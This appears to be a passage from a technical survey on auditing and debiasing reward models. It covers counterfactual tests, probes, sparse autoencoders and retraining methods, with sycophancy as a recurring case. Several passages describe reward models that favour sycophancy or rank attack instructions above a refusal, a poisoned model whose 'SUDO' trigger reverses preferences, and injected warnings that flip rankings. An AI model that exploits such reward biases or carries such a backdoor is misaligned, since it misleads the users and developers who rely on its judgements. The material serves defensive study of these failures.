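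On questions about plausible events that never happened, one candidate bias favored unsourced quotations from named officials. In one pair, the original response declined to comment on a newspaper's corrections, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor, Jane Doe. The researchers suspected a more general bias, so they wrote their own feature for specific, subtly false details about the event. Adding them raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 points corresponds to a predicted 93% or so of raters choosing the invented version.

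The search found nothing in three topics where sycophancy would be most likely: criticism of the user's own writing, emotional support, and users with a subtle misconception. This is only weak evidence that the reward model isn't sycophantic. A Skywork model of the same size often gave in to wrong suggestions in the tests by Fein and colleagues. The search may have missed sycophancy because the researchers discouraged proposals that require major changes to a response, and turning a correction into agreement is a major change. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may also share the bias. The three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose sycophantic responses far more often than people did. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 does the same, J(A) rises above 0.5 and sycophancy no longer meets the definition of a bias.

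### Comparing refinement with a single round

Refinement is worthwhile only if it works better than proposing more candidates at the start. Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 candidates: five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a single round. They call the single round best-of-N, but here the N items are hypotheses about the reward model rather than responses from a policy. They scored each search by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, with a discount for repetition:

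score = sum of R(Aᵢ) × (1 − highest similarity between Aᵢ and any stronger bias found)

The five-round search did best and the single-round search did worst. The researchers could run each search only once, and they found biases to compare on only six topics, so the ranking could be partly due to luck.

A separate experiment suggests why refinement might help. The researchers planted a bias in a reward model by adding a bonus for a feature such as headings, lists or an opening like "Sure", then checked whether the proposing model would name the feature. The proposing model could name it even when random noise was much larger than the bonus. Success depended more on how many of the sampled responses had the feature, and was highest when the feature was neither very rare nor very common. None of the sampled responses in the political topic had triple spaces, so a single round of proposals would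 have been unlikely to suggest them.

### Learning to explain the scores

Unlike this search, *RewardExplainer* uses the test results to train the model that proposes features. GPT-4o first explained why a reward model had preferred one response to another in 4,825 pairs, and a small language model learned to imitate these explanations. Each explanation names specific behaviours that an editor could add or remove. The small model then proposed behaviours for 4,000 more pairs. For each behaviour, the researchers tested whether adding it to the lower-scoring response raised the score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring response lowered the score. A second round of training made the model more likely to propose behaviours that had passed both tests.

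For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the trained model's proposals on new pairs passed both tests, compared with 32.3% before the second round of training and 35.6% for GPT-4o. Attributes chosen from a fixed list passed 21.1% of the time. More than half of the best model's explanations failed, so even plausible explanations need testing. The tests are also lenient, because any change in the expected direction counts, however small. An edit that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time.

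A behaviour can pass both tests because it makes the answer better. One prompt asked, "Why can cattle fly?" Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, as it should have. This is why the researchers look for biases only in pairs where the reward model disagreed with a clear human preference. From 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six potential biases:

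- padding the answer
- using more polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's details or emotional framing
- adding loosely related applications
- sounding more definite
- giving precise-looking estimates of uncertainty

Repeating the user's framing is the closest of these to sycophancy. A broader analysis of the same reward model also found a preference for friendly, validating language.

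The researchers then used the biases they had found to retrain three reward models. They took pairs from an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o add one of the biases to the rejected response, so that the response with the bias still lost. They mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones. A control model learned from the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, and on its sycophancy category:

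| Reward model and test | Original | Ordinary data only | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, all items | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX, sycophancy | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, all items | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, sycophancy | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B, all items | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B, sycophancy | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

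Ordinary data alone produced 60–70% of the overall improvement, so without the control, the targeted data would have looked much more effective than it was. On sycophancy, ordinary data made all three reward models worse. The targeted data raised two of them above their starting scores, but the Skywork model ended 2.4 points below where it started. Judging by the percentages, the category has 210 items, so this drop is five answers and may be chance.

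### Searching for failures instead of features

Researchers can also search for individual mistakes without any hypothesis about their cause. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's scores to steer a policy as it writes a response. To find good responses that score too low, they start with a policy trained on human preferences. At each step, they pick one of the policy's most probable next words that lowers the score while keeping the text reasonably fluent. The result counts as a failure of the reward model if it is still clearly a good response but scores below the bad response in the original pair. To find bad responses that score too high, they train a policy on reversed preferences and steer it towards higher scores.

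The guided search found both bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores. Random edits and GPT-4-style rewriting of listed attributes also found the bad responses, but did poorly at finding the good ones. In one example, a user asked how to attack a financial institution's computers. A refusal scored −1.2, while instructions for the attack scored 2.1. The refusal was full of misspellings and stray capitals, so it may have deserved to lose some points, but it should still have scored higher than the instructions.

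Pathmanathan and Huang added corrected failures based on 5% of the training pairs to the original data and trained the reward model again. In the 2026 version of their paper, they report that this improved robustness to changes such as padding, misspelling and repetition by 35–45% on average. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, which are small drops for a test of 512 pairs. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the failures alone reduced its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to guessing.

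This method finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them. Someone still has to work out what the examples have in common and test that feature.

### Searching the preference data

A developer can also look for hidden patterns in the comparisons before training a reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites such numbers as a few interpretable features, reduced each difference to about 4 active features out of 32. A language model named each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong, and the researchers dropped names that failed to predict where the feature appeared in other pairs. They then estimated how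 each feature related to the raters' choices:

P(first response chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

This separates what a dataset can measure from what its raters prefer. If both responses in every pair are equally blunt, the data contain no information about whether the raters prefer blunt responses.

In Chatbot Arena, refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the other response had complied with a harmful request. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and other scores hardly changed. Because only the labels had changed, this is good evidence that training on the original comparisons had made the reward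 model give refusals lower scores.

Preferences also differed between datasets. Reddit users preferred critical responses that stressed harms, while Community Alignment's raters preferred optimistic responses that left out criticism. A developer who mixes the two datasets may therefore be training a reward model on opposite preferences about telling people what they want to hear.

Data search can miss important cases of sycophancy because the embeddings represent the responses without the prompt, and whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said. The researchers also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show which answer is right. The method could detect a phrase like "you're absolutely right" but not a response that adopts the user's wrong answer without saying that it agrees.

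Searching the data also can't reveal a bias that comes from somewhere else, such as the values Christian and colleagues traced to the base model. Searching the reward model can detect a bias from any source, but searching the data is more useful for finding the comparisons that a developer needs to fix.

### Checking for false positives

A candidate bias may be a false positive because the rewrite changed something besides the intended feature. To save money, Wang and colleagues usually compared an original response with a single rewrite, a design Reber and colleagues had shown to be unreliable. Using three rewriting models protects against unintended changes specific to one model, but not against those all three tend to make, such as correcting typos.

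Some of their pairs also change more than the named feature. One original response to a conspiracy theorist was just "I can't help with that." The rewrite added a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic was distressing, which lengthened the response from 5 words to 18. The reward model may have rewarded the advice, or it may have penalized such a short refusal. Adding a different harmless sentence of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

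As another check, Wang and colleagues showed the pairs to a language model that didn't know the intended feature and asked what differed. The answer nearly always matched that feature. *RewardExplainer* tries to prevent unintended changes by first quoting the few words that show the behaviour, then concentrating the edit there. This raised the average quality score for rewrites that remove a behaviour from 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10.

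A feature can also be a false positive because it improves the answer. For example, many people would approve of advising a distressed person to seek help, whatever the judge's verdict. Comparing the reward model with human choices, as *RewardExplainer* does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a response that is worse overall can still have real merits, and a test may flag one of them as the bias. The safest check is to have people judge the counterfactual pairs without knowing which version the reward model scored higher.

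Patterns in preference data are only correlations, so they need a further check. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that the topic was mostly irrelevant to what users had asked. Testing a reward model trained on these data with prompts about sustainability would show whether it penalises the topic even when a user asks about it.

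### Checking for false negatives

A search misses a bias if the proposing model never suggests the relevant feature. Some results suggest how much might be missed. The features that Movva and colleagues found account for 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing when predicting raters' choices, so they leave about a third of what the reward model learned unexplained. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked a language model for reasons to prefer one chatbot response over another and condensed them into 15 dimensions. These captured 6% of the variation between responses' embeddings, about a seventh of what the best possible 15 directions would capture. Much of the remaining variation may be differences in subject unrelated to bias, but it could also include many features that a language model would not mention.

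Sampling responses from more varied models helps, because a feature is easier to propose when some responses have it and others don't. The list of named features is incomplete if guided search finds reward model errors that none of them explains.

When the judge or the raters share the reward model's bias, proposing more features won't help, because they will reject the feature that describes the bias. For factual questions, an answer key can replace the judge. A tester can also check the search by planting a known bias, as Wang and colleagues did for headings and lists. For sycophancy, the tester would add a bonus to the reward model's score whenever a response adopts a user's wrong suggestion, then run the whole search, including the judge. If the search misses the planted bias, then finding no sycophancy in the original reward model is little evidence that there is none.

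## Reading a bias from the reward model's activations

The tests described so far need only a reward model's scores. A tester who has the model's weights can also examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce a score. Activations can show whether the model represents a feature such as agreement with the user, and they suggest where to intervene. But they are easy to over-interpret, because a model can represent a feature that has no effect on its scores.

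### The reward head

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a hidden representation, h, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. Fein and colleagues read it from the model's final layer, at the last token (a word or word fragment) of the response. The reward head then converts h into a score. In many reward models this last step is linear, and *BiasReducer* writes it as:

r = w · h + b

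Here, w contains one weight for each number in h. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant. For two responses to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = w · (h_A − h_B)

If the difference between h_A and h_B is at right angles to w, this product is zero and the two responses get the same score, however different their representations are.

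### Building a probe from contrasting examples

A probe is a simple classifier or direction that indicates from the activations whether a feature is present. One common type is the difference-of-means probe. The tester collects responses with the feature and matching responses without it, averages h over each group and subtracts:

p = (mean h with the feature) − (mean h without it), scaled to length 1

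The probe's reading for a new response is p · h. Fein and colleagues built their length probe from long and short correct solutions to the same maths problems. For uncertainty, they compared a direct answer with the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For sycophancy, they had the user suggest an answer and compared responses that gave that answer with responses that gave a different one.

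A made-up example with only two numbers in h shows how the calculation works:

| Response | h | Probe reading | Score from head 1 | Score from head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Agrees | (6, 7) | 9.2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Disagrees | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Disagrees | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 3 | 1.2 |

The agreeing responses average (5, 6) and the disagreeing ones (2, 2). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). The average readings for the two groups are 7.8 and 2.8. With a threshold halfway between them, at 5.3, the probe classifies all four responses correctly.

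The last two columns show the scores from two possible reward heads, both with b = 0. Head 1 has w = (1, 0) and gives agreeing responses 3 points more on average. Head 2 has w = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to p, and gives both groups an average score of 0.4. The activations and the probe are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether agreement affects the score.

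Researchers often report a classifier's success as its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the feature above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Fein and colleagues trained classifiers on reward models' activations. In four of five models, the classifiers separated long from short answers with an AUC of at least 0.996. Their classifiers did much worse at separating agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.77. A classifier that detects agreement therefore does not necessarily detect sycophancy, which matters when a developer tries to remove the bias.

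A tester can also train a classifier directly on labelled examples of sycophancy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) trains one on a reward model's activations, averaged over all the tokens when the answer is open-ended.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A difference of means includes everything that differed between the two groups, not just the intended feature. A sparse autoencoder, like the one Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, instead learns a large dictionary of directions before anyone has named a feature. Here it works on the activations and approximates h as a sum of a few directions:

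h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction from the dictionary, each z shows how active that feature is, and c is a constant. Most of the z values are zero for any one response. If the autoencoder reads the final layer, substituting this sum into the reward head splits the score into separate contributions:

r ≈ (w · c + b) + z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + …

For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a w · d of 0.3 adds 0.6 points to the score. *IR³* (2026) uses this breakdown to audit reward models. Its autoencoder has an extra training penalty for errors along w, since those errors would change the score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so each score traces back to a small number of features. The breakdown doesn't apply to features from earlier layers, because the model processes them further before they reach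 the reward head.

The features have no names at first, so the tester has to match them to an attribute. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting, along with plain-text versions that used the same words. They measured how much each feature's activation changed between the two versions, scaled the mean and variance of the change to between 0 and 1, and ranked the features by:

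feature score = mean change / (variance of the change + a small constant)

This ranking favours features that respond strongly and consistently to formatting. One of the top-ranked features responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text. GPT-4o-mini had described it as marking sections that highlight an item's key attributes, so a tester searching the automatic descriptions for "formatting" could have missed it.

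Choosing the feature that correlates best with an attribute can also give a poor match. In *BiasReducer*, features chosen this way from an ordinary autoencoder had an average correlation of 0.26 with their attributes on new data. Reserving a feature for each attribute and training it on measured differences and controlled rewrites raised the average correlation to 0.55.

Features that separate two groups of texts well can be tracking something other than the property of interest. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations during high- and low-reward reasoning. Some features separated the two groups well, but mainly by whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones. Length, a boxed answer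 and a closed reasoning block predicted the group with an AUC of 0.70 without any activations. Testers should therefore check how well the text alone predicts the label before concluding that a probe detects something subtle.

### Decodable, used and removable

"The bias is in the activations" can mean that a probe can detect the feature, that the score depends on it, or that removing it would correct the score. Each claim needs its own intervention:

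| Claim | Intervention | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is decodable | Edit the feature in new texts | The probe's reading changes as expected, but stays about the same after an unrelated edit |
| The score depends on the feature | Strengthen or weaken the feature in the activations, with the text unchanged | The score changes more than it does for random directions |
| Removing the feature corrects the score | Remove the feature and repeat the counterfactual test | The unjustified score gap shrinks, good rankings survive, and removing random features works less well |

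*BiasReducer* includes a test of the first kind, in which controlled rewrites moved its features in the expected direction 99% of the time. To test whether the score depends on a feature, a tester can add a multiple of the probe direction, a × p, to h. At the final layer, this changes the score by exactly a(w · p). In the two-dimensional example, w · p is 0.6 for head 1 and 0 for head 2.

The comparison with random directions is needed because almost any disturbance changes the score a little. For random directions of length 1, w · p averages zero, with a standard deviation equal to the length of w divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64 of the length of w. If w · p for the probe is no larger than this, moving along the probe direction changes the score no more than moving along a typical random direction. No such formula exists for earlier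 layers, so the tester has to run the rest of the model with many random directions of the same length. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) applies the same logic to language models that write answers. It locates sycophancy with probes, then adds the probe directions to test their effect on behaviour.

Removing a direction that a reward model's score depends on can make the model worse. Sun and colleagues took the average difference in activations between formatted and plain answers and subtracted it from the activations of a Skywork reward model. The model went from favouring formatted text to favouring plain text. Its accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% when only the wrong answer had formatting, but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% when only the correct answer did.

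### A deliberately poisoned reward model

These claims are easier to test on a reward model with a planted fault, because the tester knows what causes the errors. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. When the word SUDO appears just before the assistant's turn, the model usually prefers the worse response.

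The researchers took pairs from hh-rlhf that the reward model ranked correctly. They then tried to reverse each ranking without changing which response a person would prefer, in three ways:

- For paraphrases, they located the five tokens in each response with the most influence on the score, and GPT-4o reworded the text there. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the ranking reversed. This worked on 30.7% of pairs.
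- For injections, they added a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one. This worked on 26.6% of pairs.
- For the backdoor, they added SUDO to the prompt and left the responses alone. This worked on 92.5% of pairs.

Only the successful reversals went into the later experiments. For each pair, the researchers averaged the activations at layer 12 over each response and took the absolute difference between the two responses. Classifiers then had to distinguish altered pairs from originals. The table shows their accuracy:

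| Classifier and input | Paraphrase | Injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, raw activations | 49.2% | 81.0% | 53.3% |
| Small neural network, raw activations | 51.4% | 73.6% | 54.3% |
| Small neural network, principal components | 48.6% | 71.1% | 34.5% |
| Small neural network, autoencoder features | 92.7% | 98.2% | 92.7% |

The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, because only the input differs. The autoencoder computes its features from the same layer's activations, so those activations must contain the information that the other classifiers failed to find. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a reward model doesn't represent a feature.

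The 34.5% result is well below chance, possibly because the data was split randomly into training and test sets. If a pair's original is in the training set and its altered version is in the test set, a classifier that recognises the pair will wrongly give the altered version the original's label. This could have lowered the other results for raw activations too. Keeping both versions in the same set would avoid this.

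The paraphrase result may also overstate what the autoencoder features reveal. GPT-4o had reworded all of the altered responses and none of the originals, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. On a Skywork reward model, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote the test paraphrases instead of GPT-4o. Paraphrases that leave the ranking unchanged would be a better comparison group.

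#### Suppressing the features

The researchers next ranked the autoencoder features by how much their average activation rose in the altered versions. They suppressed the top 200 and counted how many of the reversed rankings became correct again. As a control, they suppressed 200 features chosen at random:

| Suppressed features | Paraphrase | Injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 selected features | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
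| 200 random features | 34.8% | 27.0% | 14.1% |

For the backdoor, the difference is strong evidence that the reversals depended on the selected features and that suppressing them corrects the score. For injections, suppressing the selected features also worked better than suppressing random ones, but half of the rankings stayed wrong. For paraphrases, the 35.4% is not good evidence of even partial success, because suppressing random features worked almost as well as suppressing the features that had risen most. This was true even though a classifier could detect these paraphrases with 92.7% accuracy.

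Random suppression probably works as well as it does because the paraphrasing stopped as soon as a ranking reversed. Many of these pairs would then be nearly tied, so any disturbance could restore the original ranking in some of them. The researchers suggest that the selected features did poorly because paraphrasing makes small changes to many features, some of which also carry legitimate meaning.

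Suppression also damaged some rankings of unaltered pairs. The losses were about 4% for the backdoor and 13–18% for the other two alterations, and were similar whether the suppressed features were selected or random. Losses can be much larger in an ordinary reward model. In Skywork's Qwen3-4B model, suppressing the paraphrase features restored 44.0% of the reversed rankings but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%.

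### Features related to safety

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in two small reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons. For each of 16,384 autoencoder features, they added up its activation over all the chosen responses (A⁺) and all the rejected ones (A⁻), then calculated:

s = (A⁺ − A⁻) / (A⁺ + A⁻ + C)

The constant C is the average of A⁺ + A⁻ over all features. Without it, a feature active in only a single chosen response would get the maximum score of 1. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 features rated 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating over 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points.

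A high relevance rating doesn't guarantee that the description is right. Feature 11702 was more active in rejected responses, although both GPT-4o and a human described it as marking text that avoids harm. In one example, the rejected response refused to explain how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature may therefore respond to needless caution.

To test the 32 features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the comparisons in which the chosen response looked safest relative to the rejected one. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these comparisons and trained new reward models. With 5% of the data swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench safety questions fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on chat questions rose slightly. When a random 5% was swapped instead, safety accuracy was 92.8%. The features can therefore be used to find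 comparisons that teach a reward model about safety. This doesn't show that the original model's scores depended on the features, because the experiment changed the data and trained a new model.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested that dependence directly by multiplying the activation of feature 3389, which is associated with refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence, by five. The scores of the chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 points in 20 chat comparisons. The chat result is a weak control because the feature was almost inactive there, so multiplying it by five changed little. A better control would be to multiply other features that were active in the same safety responses.

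## Removing a bias by retraining the reward model

Once a test has confirmed a bias, a developer who controls the training can retrain the reward model. The methods for doing this change the comparisons the model learns from, the objective it minimises or the form of the model. Some work only if the developer specifies the bias first, while others are meant to make the reward model respond to quality in general. Researchers have tested several of these methods on sycophancy, but mostly on an artificial version of it.

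### Changing the data

#### Adding comparisons in which the bias loses

If responses with some feature win too often in the training data, a developer can add comparisons in which they lose. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for each of their five features, using a technique called counterfactual data augmentation. They found existing comparisons in which neither response had the feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. A made-up example for sycophancy:

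| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | I've heard goldfish have a three-second memory. Is that why mine swims in circles? |
| Chosen response | No, goldfish can remember things for months. Yours probably circles because the bowl is small. |
| Rejected response | Goldfish swim in circles because they like it. |
| Rejected response, rewritten | You make a great point about goldfish! They swim in circles because they like it. |

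The new training example contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rewritten rejected response, with the chosen response still labeled as preferred. Nobody has to judge the pair again, because just making a rejected response more agreeable shouldn't make it better than the chosen one.

The researchers fine-tuned four reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, then repeated their original tests. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, in skew (preference for the version with the feature) and miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority):

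| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Mean miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the mean gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. However, vagueness and jargon account for the whole drop in miscalibration. On the other three features, miscalibration rose by an average of 1.7 points.

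#### Why sycophancy got worse

For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before the retraining, the reward models already preferred the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, and the new examples made them prefer it even less.

The way the examples are built makes this likely. Suppose the chosen response scores d points more than the original rejected one, and the reward model gives a bonus of w points for agreement. After the rewrite, the predicted probability of the correct choice is σ(d − w). The training loss keeps falling as w drops, even below zero, where the bonus becomes a penalty. Because the agreeable response loses in every added example, the reward model learns to penalize agreement rather than ignore it. This does little harm when the original bonus is large, as it seems to have been for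 vagueness. When the bonus is already close to the right value, only the short training run limits the damage.

The rise is uncertain, since it amounts to about three of the 85 pairs with a majority vote and the interval comfortably includes zero. The interval was calculated as if the measurements before and after retraining came from separate samples, but both used the same pairs, so a paired analysis might give a clearer answer. It would not solve the larger problem, which is that the human majority on these pairs is close to random. A reward model that moves away from that majority may therefore have become better or worse at preferring accuracy to agreement.

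The examples also target only part of sycophancy. GPT-4o was instructed to make the response more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, which mostly changes its tone. A reward model could learn to give warm phrases lower scores and still favor responses that agree with a user's wrong answer. To correct this, a developer could write pairs in which the rejected response adopts a wrong suggestion, and an equal number in which the chosen response adopts a correct one. Agreement alone would then not predict which response was chosen, so the reward model would have to use accuracy.

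The researchers also trained one model on vagueness, jargon and length together, with 500 examples of each, but left out sycophancy and lists. Skew for length fell to 45.2%, still well above the human rate, and skew for jargon fell almost to the human rate. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9% on average. The study has no control model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. In *RewardExplainer*, ordinary data accounted for most of the overall improvement.

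#### Adding comparisons without naming the bias

RRM, a method Tianqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds training pairs that include responses borrowed from other prompts. A response written for the prompt is labeled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses are labeled a tie. The borrowed responses can be just as long and well formatted as the real ones, so the reward model can't rely on length or formatting to predict these labels. The developer doesn't need to know which superficial features the model had been using.

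Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine a similar idea with rewrites that change the quality of an answer. Their method, CROME, works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse. The better version wins the new comparison.
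3. The researchers attach pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so they label the pair a tie.
4. They keep the new comparisons that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

For a tie, the training penalty depends on the difference d between the two scores:

tie penalty = −½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)]

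The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 for a difference of 1 and 1.13 for a difference of 2. The ties are needed because rewriting an answer to change its quality usually changes other attributes too. A more thorough answer is also longer, for example, so training on rewrites alone could teach the reward model to favour length. When the same two answers appear under an unrelated question, one is still longer but neither is more useful, so labelling them a tie discourages the model from rewarding length itself.

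The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for three Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, all trained with the same original comparisons:

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |

CROME's advantage over RRM comes mainly from safety, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. CROME helped more when the reward model read both responses together instead of scoring each separately. This version scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 82.5% for RRM. It was also more accurate than its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text, although it was not trained directly on such changes. Replacing Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a weaker open model, reduced CROME's lead on RewardBench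 from 5.3 points to 2.6.

Best-of-N selection gave similar results. With 32 candidate answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 45.5% of cases and RRM's in 22.0%, and the rest were ties. With four candidates, the figures were 28.0% and 14.1%. CROME's lead grew with more candidates, which is encouraging because a larger set is more likely to contain an answer that exploits a bias. However, GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison by human judges.

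The main experiments do not test sycophancy, and the tie comparisons are poorly suited to removing it. Whether a response agrees with the user depends on the prompt. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the response is "You're right, it's 5." If the same response appears under a question about gardening, it no longer agrees with the user's claim. Training on the tie could teach the reward model to ignore the words "you're right", but not to stop rewarding responses that adopt the user's answer. RRM's borrowed responses have the same limitation. CROME's rewrites could help more, because they include pairs with one less accurate answer, but only if enough of the prompts contain a user's mistaken opinion.

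### Changing the training objective

Instead of adding comparisons, a developer can keep the data and add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = preference loss + λ × bias penalty

The setting λ controls the weight of the penalty. Every method of this kind needs a measurement of the biased feature for each response or pair. Length is easy to measure, but someone has to label the data for sycophancy.

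#### Penalising information about the bias

In DIR, the method that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose, a small classifier tries to recover the bias from the reward model's activations. It receives the difference between the final hidden representations of the chosen and rejected responses, and predicts a label such as whether the chosen one is longer. The reward model then learns to make that prediction fail. For each training pair, the penalty is:

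penalty = ln q(pair's own label) − average of ln q(label) over all labels in the batch

Here, q is the probability the classifier assigns to a label. Suppose half the pairs in the batch have each label. If the classifier gives a pair's own label a probability of 90%, the penalty is −0.11 − (−1.20), or about 1.1. If the classifier can only guess, it gives each label 50% and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model, because a weak classifier would make the bias look smaller than it is.

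The penalty approximates an upper bound on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information captures relationships that a correlation misses. For example, the scores of a reward model that favours medium-length answers can have no overall correlation with length, even though length affects them. The method's justification is that the reward model computes its scores from the hidden representations, so if those contain no information about the bias, the scores can't either.

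The corrected reward model kept much of its bias toward length. On RM-Bench, another general test of reward models, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.533 to 0.468. Length therefore accounted for about 28% of the variation in scores before the correction and 22% after it (the squares of the correlations). However, a policy trained with the corrected reward model wrote shorter answers than the original policy, averaging 679 tokens instead of 754, and did better on a set of general benchmarks.

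The method can overcorrect when λ is too high. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard questions from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced it from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy ones, where simple cues are often enough to find the better answer. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped considerably. Li and colleagues therefore used λ = 1 in their main experiments. At that setting, training took about a third longer than ordinary training and needed almost the same amount of memory.

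#### An artificial test of sycophancy

To test the method on sycophancy, Li and colleagues added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to one response in 20%, 40% or 80% of their training pairs. In some runs, the sentence was in the chosen response 70% of the time, so it was a sign of a good answer. In others it was there only 30% of the time, so it was a sign of a bad one. They then added the sentence to the rejected response in test pairs and measured accuracy:

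| Pairs containing the sentence | Ordinary training, sentence mostly in losers | Ordinary training, mostly in winners | DIR, mostly in losers | DIR, mostly in winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.0% | 83.1% | 93.6% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 93.9% | 88.6% |
| 80% | 90.7% | 79.7% | 92.2% | 86.2% |

DIR was more accurate than ordinary training in all six settings. But a reward model that ignored the sentence would be equally accurate whether the sentence had mostly appeared in winners or losers during training. The difference in accuracy between those two conditions averaged 8.4 points with ordinary training and 6.6 points with DIR. By this measure, the penalty removed only about a fifth of the sentence's influence, and some of the higher accuracy must have another cause.

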